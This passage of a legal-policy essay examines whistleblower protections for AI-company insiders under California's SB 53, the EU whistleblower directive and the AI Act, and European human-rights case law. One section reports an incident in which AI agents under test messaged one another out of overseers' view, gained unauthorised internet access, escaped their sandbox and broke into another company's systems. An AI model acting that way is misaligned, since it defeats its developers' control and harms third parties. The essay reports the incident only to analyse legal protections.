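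If the allegations are true, Haugen's leak left the next insider with less to disclose. An insider cannot leak a study the company never carried out, and sharing privileged documents carries extra legal risk. AI companies could respond to a leak about test results in the same way, by testing less or by routing the results through lawyers.

Congress was involved earlier than in Haugen's case. WCPO reports that three senators had asked Meta for records of its youth research the week before the hearing. The hearing took place on 9 September, the day after the *Post*'s story, whereas Haugen testified 22 days after the *Journal*'s first article. Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under their own names. Sattizahn had left Meta in 2024 and Savage in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025), so neither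 had a job there to lose. The senators' letter cites exhibits under code names such as "Charlie" and "Delta". Unlike Haugen, who acted alone, a group can therefore provide public witnesses without exposing every member.

The disclosures led quickly to a hearing, but not to an equally quick penalty. The following week, Blackburn and other senators demanded information about children under 13 on Meta's platforms and about how the company reviewed research proposals. The changes announced in the 2026 settlement concern Facebook and Instagram, not virtual reality. It may be too early to call the disclosures a failure, since the states took more than two years to sue after Haugen's leak.

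### What the combined route costs

By October 2021, Whistleblower Aid had spent well over $250,000 on Haugen's case. The money paid for legal fees, security, media coaching, travel, equipment and a team to redact documents. Tye had spent about $13,000 on lawyers in 2014, when he used official channels to raise concerns about government surveillance. The cases are too different for a strict comparison, but much of Haugen's bill came from appearing in public and handling a huge number of documents. A single anonymous tip to the SEC would presumably cost far less.

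Haugen had free lawyers and savings from cryptocurrency, advantages few insiders will have. Tye explained that a charity like his can't raise money for a case while it is secret, and most of the work is done by the time the public hears of it. Critics can also target the donors. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* reported that Pierre Omidyar, a billionaire critic of large technology companies, had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. His organisation Luminate also paid for Haugen's travel in Europe, and her critics used the connection to question her independence.

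The legal risk can last much longer than the news coverage. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, says she went to the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress before publishing a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. But when Facebook fired her in 2017, she had signed a severance agreement that included a non-disparagement clause and required disputes to be settled in private arbitration.

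In *Complaint*, the lawsuit she filed against Meta on 25 June 2026, Wynn-Williams (2026) says Meta began an arbitration just as the book was due to appear. An emergency arbitrator could not stop the publishers, who had never signed the agreement, but he restricted what she could say. She alleges that Meta is seeking millions of dollars in damages and has asked for sanctions over public appearances at which she mentioned neither the company nor the book. Meta has called the book false and defamatory.

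The timing suggests that Wynn-Williams's book, more than her reports to the authorities, prompted the arbitration. Those earlier reports did not protect her from a claim over what she published. Haugen's case had made going to the authorities and the press together look safer than it is, because Facebook chose not to test its rights in court. More than a year after the book's publication, Wynn-Williams was still under the arbitrator's order and was asking a federal judge to lift it.

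## California's SB 53

The insiders at OpenAI and Meta had to present concerns about secrecy or safety as breaches of securities law. California's SB 53 offers some AI workers a more direct route. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and since 1 January 2026 it has protected certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if their company has broken no law. It does not protect anyone who takes the same concern to a journalist.

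State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets transparency rules for AI companies and adds whistleblower protections to the Labor Code, starting at section 1107. The transparency rules also matter to insiders, because any employee can report a breach of them as a violation of state law.

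### New rules that employees can report a company for breaking

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it
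- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- tell that office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith

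The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's main success for whistleblowers, because it greatly increases the number of safety problems that employees can report to the authorities. In January 2026, the institute listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The list is probably longer now, since companies keep training larger models.

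The new rules would help the tester in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, whose company publicly misstated its test results. If the false statement concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework, she could report it to the state with legal protection. The law might not protect her for reporting the danger itself, because the expected damage is too small and the company's model attacks only after a person gets around its safeguards. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which the institute reads as excluding any attack that a human directs.

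People can disagree about whether a company has broken its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). To be protected, an employee who reported the same thing would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, not proof that it had.

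### The older law and the new one

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024) covers every industry. SB 53 leaves it in place and adds section 1107.1, which covers a smaller group of people.

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees of a frontier developer |
| Subject | A breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A breach of SB 53's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
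| Recipients outside the company | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | Someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach | Someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

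The new section mainly adds protection for reporting dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Its wording resembles the "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. The harm must also result from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

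SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from entering into or enforcing agreements that stop covered employees from making protected reports. An NDA can no longer lawfully prevent those employees from reporting to the Attorney General on these subjects, though it can still bar them from talking to a newspaper.

The older section, 1102.5, is stronger in some respects. It forbids employers to retaliate because they believe an employee "may disclose" information, whereas section 1107.1 mentions only retaliation for disclosing. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity and those whose relatives have reported lawbreaking. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. That criticism is fair for reports of catastrophic risk, but section 1102.5 already covers relatives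 when the report concerns lawbreaking.

The older section is weak on trade secrets because it does not restrict employers from acting against employees who violate their confidentiality. Section 1107.1 has no such exception. However, federal immunity from trade-secret lawsuits covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have it. She could argue that a lawsuit over her report was illegal retaliation, but no court appears to have decided this.

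### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that causes death, injury or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
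- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

It is unclear how many people have such responsibilities. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, so a researcher who trains models may not know whether she qualifies before she needs the protection.

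Covered employees can report a danger before any harm occurs, provided it is serious enough. The statute uses the list of four kinds of incident only to define who is covered, but the list has caused some confusion. In a December 2025 investigation, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that the law protects reports of only these incidents, most of which require that someone has already been hurt.

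Earlier versions of the bill protected many more people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes protections for employees, contractors and outside organisations that assess catastrophic risks for a developer. A working group convened by Newsom had recommended similarly broad coverage in June. Between 2 and 5 September, lawmakers replaced dozens of lines of the bill, and contractors, outside assessors and most ordinary employees lost the special protection. The committee's September analysis lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opposition.

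The final law made danger easier to report in one way, by lowering the threshold from a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50. But the July version would have counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" and included models that merely assist in a cyberattack, so a model that helped many criminals carry out separate attacks would have been easier to report under that version.

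Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, point out that a company can ignore an outside evaluator's warning and use an NDA to stop the evaluator from taking it to a regulator. They think a good lawyer might persuade a court that certain contractors are employees. Section 1102.5 may also help some agency workers who report lawbreaking, since its definition of an employer includes certain businesses that use workers supplied by another company. A contractor couldn't safely rely on either argument.

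### Where a report can go

Neither section lists journalists. The statute protects only reports to the listed recipients, with no exception for emergencies, although Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, describes it as protecting covered employees who "warn the public". A lawyer could cite the instruction that courts should construe SB 53 liberally, but a court would have to read the list very liberally to include the press.

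Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI are both unsure whether members of Congress count as a "federal authority". This matters because Congress played a large part in the OpenAI and Meta disclosures. OpenAI's insiders, for example, sent a senator their complaint about contracts. A covered employee who sends a senator a warning about a catastrophic risk may not get the protection she would have had if she had sent it to the Attorney General.

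The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the new list either, even though companies must report their own incidents to it. An employee who believes a company has broken the law can report it to the office under section 1102.5, since the office is a government agency, but one who knows only of a danger that breaks no law should report it elsewhere.

SB 53 gives external reports some confidentiality, although the institute writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements. The law lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a rival company cannot obtain them with a records request.

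The protection is weaker after that first review. The Attorney General may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include risks to the employee's identity. The confidential papers about Facebook and OpenAI reached the press through Congress, so an insider has reason to worry about who might eventually see a report.

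### The anonymous internal process

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has violated the transparency rules. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

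This is part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories requested in 2024, although the reports have to reach only the company's leadership, not regulators or outside experts. Still, quarterly reports make it harder for a manager to suppress a concern and for directors to claim later that nobody told them.

The process has several weaknesses. SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, who represent the company, not the employee. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from working out who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem. The company must tell covered employees about their rights through workplace notices or an annual written notice. Outsiders could judge the process if the company published its whistleblowing policy, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so.

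An employee needs only good faith to submit a report through the anonymous process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely but unreasonably fears a catastrophe may therefore use the process and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

### What an employee can win, and what a company can lose

If a company dismisses a covered employee after a protected report, she can sue. She must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This burden helps the employee considerably, because employers can usually find some other reason for a dismissal.

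She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence. An order could bring relief much faster than the OSHA complaint that the Boeing auditors abandoned after more than nine months, and an appeal does not suspend it. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

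Luskin objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which leaves companies room to dispute them. Employees can, however, combine its remedies with those in other California laws. The statute does not cancel agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, like the one Meta has used against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's best-known penalty, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only from a large frontier developer that breaks the transparency rules, for example by misleading the public or failing to report an incident. The fine does not cover retaliation, though commentators sometimes confuse it with employees' remedies for retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the fine alongside employees' retaliation claims,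 so a hurried reader could easily conclude that a company risks $1 million for firing a whistleblower.

The civil penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, and it goes to the employee. That is 0.002 percent of the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. The penalty applies to violations of "this section", so it may not be available to someone who reported only a catastrophic risk under the section SB 53 added. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent than the penalty, if she can afford to bring one.

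### A warning before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that shows how the danger threshold might work. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some of its staff saw early signs weeks before the attack.

During training runs in May, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. On 26 May one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' messages. The company rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.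 OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Suppose a member of the internal team had realised in late May that the agents might break into another company. She would probably be a covered employee if her job was to watch for models escaping control. A colleague who only maintained the software might not be covered.

The law would cover this kind of danger, since the agents were evading control and might carry out a cyberattack without human direction. But if the employee had predicted exactly what happened, the harm she described would almost certainly have been too small to meet the law's threshold. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI's account mentions no injuries, and nothing in it suggests damage close to $1 billion.

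She could argue that she predicted more serious harm. The legal test is what she had reasonable cause to believe in May, not what happened in July, and agents that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital or a power company. But the danger has to be "specific and substantial", and a fear that the agents will attack something important may not be specific enough if she has no particular target or route in mind.

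In May, she would have been safer arguing that OpenAI was breaking one of the transparency rules. OpenAI later said it had not extended its most powerful safeguards to all internal evaluations. If its published framework had promised safeguards that the models in those evaluations lacked, any employee could have reported the breach, however large or small the danger.

She might also have argued that OpenAI had failed to report a critical safety incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to incidents of deception, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents' first unauthorised messages came during training, and the July test measured their skill at hacking. If the May activity was a reportable incident,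 OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have run out by mid-June.

That argument would still have been hard to win, because she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents had used deception against OpenAI and that their behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the whole affair fell outside the law's disclosure rules.

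She would have had stronger protection once the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It is less clear that a company commits the offence when its model acts without instructions. But an employee who discovered the intrusion would have had a plausible reason to believe someone had broken the law. Section 1102.5 might then have protected any OpenAI employee who reported it to the police. Her protection would therefore have been weakest in May, when a warning could have prevented the attack.

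The anonymous internal process might have been too slow even if she qualified to use it. After a report on 31 May, the company would have owed her only one monthly update before the attack. A quarterly report might not have reached the directors until late August. A direct warning to someone who could stop the tests would have been much faster, but the law protects a conversation with a manager only if its subject qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 does not protect employees who warn internally that a critical safety incident might happen.

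OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff should escalate concerns and who can stop a test. Such rules could have helped more in May than a right to sue after being fired. But the rules depend on the company, so an insider who distrusts her managers may still prefer a journalist.

### Why lawmakers kept the protection narrow

SB 53's supporters defend the narrow coverage as a compromise. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the chance that some would use the law unfairly against their employers. He also took seriously the companies' wish to protect their trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI sees a possible benefit in the narrow coverage, because staff who work on critical incidents are likely to send the authorities better-informed reports.

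The concern about trade secrets is a better reason to limit who can receive disclosures than to limit who is protected for making them. Because SB 53 does not protect leaks to the press, a covered contractor would have been protected only when disclosing secrets to officials or to people inside the company. Officials might mishandle those secrets, but that risk also exists when employees disclose them.

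Wiener called the protection for reporting dangers that break no law "a very bold new step". The Public Press disagreed, noting that federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries already protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards. Wiener's claim is more persuasive if it refers only to private AI companies in California, where section 1102.5 had covered only reports of lawbreaking.

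Critics object most strongly to the size of the threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a problem would cause. That somewhat overstates the burden, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. Yet an employee must still decide whether a new kind of accident could seriously hurt more than 50 people. The institute calls the figure unprecedented and points out that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

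SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An engineer who feared that a military project would cause a disaster might therefore have no protection under the new section. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, which adds to the uncertainty.

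### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed escapes of their own soon after the Hugging Face incident.

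OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for the request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

The published wording did not mention whistleblowers, but the change could still help them. If the law required companies to monitor models in training, a failure to do so would be a breach that any employee could report under section 1102.5. An employee who noticed unmonitored agents in May would no longer need to predict how many people the agents might hurt. However, OpenAI made its request less than six weeks before Newsom's deadline for signing the session's bills, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State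 AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives as 30 September.

### What the Attorney General can do with a report

The Attorney General can sue for the $1 million fines when a report shows that a large frontier developer has broken the transparency rules. If the reported danger is lawful, however, the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene, and it doubts that the Office of Emergency Services can make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 therefore protects a covered employee who reports a lawful catastrophic risk, but it does not ensure that anyone can stop it.

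Officials also need to understand the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, so the result may reflect only a few people's views. The Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert, which they welcomed as a start.

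By early December 2026, no covered employee appeared to have publicly invoked the new protections. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because the reports are confidential and the law is less than a year old. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might benefit from the protections, but only if they made a qualifying report to a listed recipient.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the governor and the legislature an annual anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These summaries should provide the first official evidence of how often insiders use the new route. They will not count internal reports, reports made only to federal authorities or reports by other employees under section 1102.5. The law also does not require the Attorney General to disclose in them whether the office took any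 action.

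## The EU whistleblower directive and the AI Act

European Union law sometimes protects people who take a concern about AI to a newspaper, which SB 53 never does. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the whistleblower directive, requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they discover through their work. Under certain conditions it also protects people who go public. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An engineer in Paris may therefore have legal protection for a disclosure to a journalist that could get a colleague in San Francisco fired.

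### How the AI Act came under the directive

The directive applies to listed areas of EU law, such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. The EU adopted it in 2019, before it had a law on AI. The AI Act fills that gap with Article 87, under which the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

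Article 87 has no starting date of its own, so it applies from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, but the amended timetable changes the dates only for other parts of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

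The amendments affected what an insider can report by postponing the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a company does not break the law by ignoring those rules.

The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, already apply. Companies that provide the most capable of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents.

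These duties could help the tester in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, whose company released a model with safeguards that its own staff considered easy to defeat. Unlike SB 53, the directive sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. If her company sells the model in the EU, she could argue that weak safeguards breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. The company would reply that its safeguards were adequate, but she would not have to prove otherwise to be protected.

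Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for AI workers, consider it unclear whether the directive covers dangers from models a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents were undergoing internal tests when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so an employee who had foreseen the attack might have faced this uncertainty.

### Who can report, and how sure they must be

The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does. Contractors, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and suppliers' staff can qualify if they learned of a breach through their work. Former employees qualify too, as do job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The directive would cover an outside evaluator hired to test a company's model, but SB 53 would not.

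States must also protect colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and "facilitators", who help someone report in confidence. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals count as facilitators. A support organisation like Whistleblower Aid, which helped Frances Haugen, would not qualify.

An insider must have reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that the information is true and that the directive covers it. She does not lose protection because of an honest mistake. Her motives are irrelevant according to the preamble, so an employer cannot defeat her claim by showing that she was angry about a missed promotion. The preamble excludes unsubstantiated rumours, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

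Under the EU whistleblower directive, an insider can report a breach that has not yet happened but very likely will, or an attempt to conceal one. The directive also covers conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. This might include designing safety tests to miss a danger the company already knew about, even if the company carried out every test the law required.

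### Reports inside and outside the company

An insider can report to her company, a public authority or both. The directive requires states to encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the problem and she believes there is no risk of retaliation, but she may go directly to an authority.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Feedback means telling the insider what action the recipient has taken or plans to take, and why, so a company or authority can meet the deadline without having fixed the problem.

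An authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must pass it to one that can, and tell the insider it has done so. States may let authorities close cases that are clearly minor or that repeat an earlier report without adding anything meaningful, as long as the authorities explain why.

The directive's confidentiality rules are stricter than California's. Nobody outside the authorised staff may learn the insider's identity, or details that would reveal it, without her explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case and disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Even then, the authority must normally warn her first and explain its reasons in writing.

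Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. An insider who reports anonymously and is later identified still has full protection if she meets the other conditions.

### Protection from dismissal and lawsuits

The directive defines retaliation to include dismissal, demotion, threats, poor references, blacklisting, damage to someone's reputation on social media and forced psychiatric referrals. An insider who takes her employer to court has to show that she made a protected report or disclosure and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on justified grounds. Under SB 53, by contrast, an employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal.

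The directive also protects insiders from lawsuits, which most American whistleblower laws do not. An insider is not liable for breaking an NDA, for defamation or for revealing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. An employee cannot sign these rights away, even in an agreement to arbitrate future disputes like the one Sarah Wynn-Williams signed with Facebook.

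This immunity covers only necessary disclosures. The tester could disclose the results that show her company's safeguards failing, but she would struggle to justify releasing the model's weights or an unrelated business plan from the same folder.

According to the directive's preamble, insiders may also copy files they can lawfully open, or take them from the office, even if their contract says the files belong to the company. They may also escape civil liability for reading a colleague's emails or opening files they do not normally use. But national criminal law still applies if they obtain information by committing a separate crime, such as hacking. Under these rules, Haugen would probably not have been liable for photographing Facebook's internal pages, provided the photographs were necessary to reveal a breach of a law the directive covers.

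The directive does not override lawyer-client privilege or the rules on classified information. A company that routes its safety research through lawyers, as insiders accuse Meta of doing, could therefore make some evidence much riskier to disclose.

### When the directive protects going to the press

Article 15 sets out when an insider can make a "public disclosure" and keep the directive's protection. She can do so if any one of these conditions is met:

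- She reported to an authority, whether or not she had first reported internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because of an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation, or would have a low prospect of getting the breach effectively addressed, because of the particular circumstances of the case.

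According to the directive's preamble, public disclosure includes giving information to the media, posting it online and passing it to elected officials, campaign groups or trade unions. In the United States, by contrast, several laws protect reports to Congress. In Europe, sending a member of parliament a letter like the one OpenAI insiders gave Senator Grassley's office would probably have to meet the same conditions as a leak to a newspaper.

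Suppose Bullock and Arnold's tester works in Paris under a French contract, and her company has released the model in the EU. She has the test results and wants to give them to a reporter.

If an AI insider reports to a French authority on 1 March 2027, the authority should acknowledge the report by 8 March and give her feedback by about the start of June, or the start of September if it can justify the delay. If the deadline passes without feedback, she can go to a journalist with the directive's protection.

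If the authority instead tells her in May that it has opened an investigation and demanded the company's test records, she probably has to wait, even though the model is still on sale. A decision that the breach is clearly minor may also count as appropriate action. The preamble says to judge the response by objective criteria, so her disappointment with it is not enough.

A complaint to her manager would not satisfy this condition, however long he ignored it. Koivula and Koch's guide describes the condition as having reported "internally or externally", but Article 15 requires an external report. The Boeing auditors, who complained only to managers, would not have met it either.

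**Imminent or manifest danger.** Suppose the company plans to publish the model's weights the following Monday, so that anyone can download and run the model. The company could not recall the copies if criminals used them to attack a hospital. The tester would have a strong argument that the damage would be irreversible and that she had no time to wait for an authority, so she could go straight to the press.

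Her position would be weaker if people could use the model only through the company's own servers, because the company could still strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. A court might then ask why she had not given the authority a chance to act. Evidence that customers were already using the model in attacks would make the danger much easier to show.

Article 15 requires only that an insider have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may" constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She would not need to predict how many people would be hurt, as a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk in California must. But the danger must come from a breach of EU law, so a general fear that AI is advancing too quickly does not qualify.

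To show a risk of retaliation or little prospect of success, the tester might argue that only she and her manager saw the results, so any official inquiry would identify her at once. The authority would reply that it has to keep her identity confidential. She would then need to explain why confidentiality would not be enough in her case, for example because the first question to the company would reveal who had complained.

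Alternatively, she might have seen a message ordering staff to delete the test records. The directive lists the possible destruction of evidence as an example, along with collusion between an authority and the company. The words "such as" allow other reasons. An insider could argue that an authority with no AI specialists has little prospect of dealing with her report. But a complaint that regulators are generally slow or timid seems unlikely to count as a particular circumstance of the case.

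The insider's protection would not depend on which newspaper she chose or on whether it published the story responsibly, but she would still have to limit what she handed over. Detailed instructions for defeating the model's safeguards would be harder to defend as necessary than a summary of the test and its results.

Article 15 also allows for national laws that protect people who give information directly to the press as part of their freedom of expression. An insider who qualifies under such a law does not need to meet the three conditions.

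### The Strasbourg court's approach to leaks

European protection for leaks is older than the directive. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, hears claims that states have violated the convention.

Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office dismissed Iacob Guja, the head of its press department, for disclosing evidence to the press, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Guja v Moldova*. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Moldova had violated Article 10 (*Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova*, 2008). The court awarded Guja €10,000 in damages and €8,413 for costs.

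In such cases, the court now weighs six considerations, known as the Guja criteria:

- whether the whistleblower had another effective channel for the disclosure
- whether the information was authentic
- whether the whistleblower acted in good faith
- how much the public interest required the disclosure
- how much harm it did to the employer
- how severe the punishment was

Raphaël Halet's case tested these criteria at a private company. While working for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, he gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. Another insider had already leaked about 45,000 pages of confidential documents, including 20,000 pages of tax documents. Luxembourg's courts convicted Halet of breaching professional secrecy and fined him. In 2021, a smaller panel of Strasbourg judges found no violation.

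In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), heard by the European Court of Human Rights, the government argued that Halet's 16 documents added little because they illustrated long-known standard practices, and that he had chosen the companies for their fame. Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a French whistleblower charity, replied that insiders often have to raise an alarm several times before an authority deals with it, and that press coverage is usually necessary for lasting change.

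Voorhoof (2023) reports in *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection* that the court's Grand Chamber ruled for Halet by 12 votes to 5. The Grand Chamber considered the punishment serious even though the fine was small. ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg* explains that the judges expected his dismissal and criminal conviction together to deter other whistleblowers.

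Halet's victory matters to AI insiders because a second or third leak about the same danger may still deserve protection. It may also help insiders whose company has broken no law. The directive requires a breach, or at least conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, whereas Halet won over documents showing practices that the Luxembourg government described as standard.

The Strasbourg approach is hard to predict because an insider has to guess how judges will balance the public interest against the harm to her employer. The directive has no such balancing test. Halet's case divided the judges, and Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2023), in *Halet v Luxembourg*, put his legal battle at more than ten years. An insider must also normally go through the national courts before applying to Strasbourg.

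The European Convention on Human Rights also applies outside the EU. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The United Kingdom has left the EU but is still bound by the convention. A DeepMind employee on a British contract would not normally have the directive's protection. She would have to rely on British law first, and if that failed to protect her freedom of expression, she could then complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

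### The AI Office's anonymous tool

The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to an AI provider can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The Commission says a secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are.

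According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office should confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It should then give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

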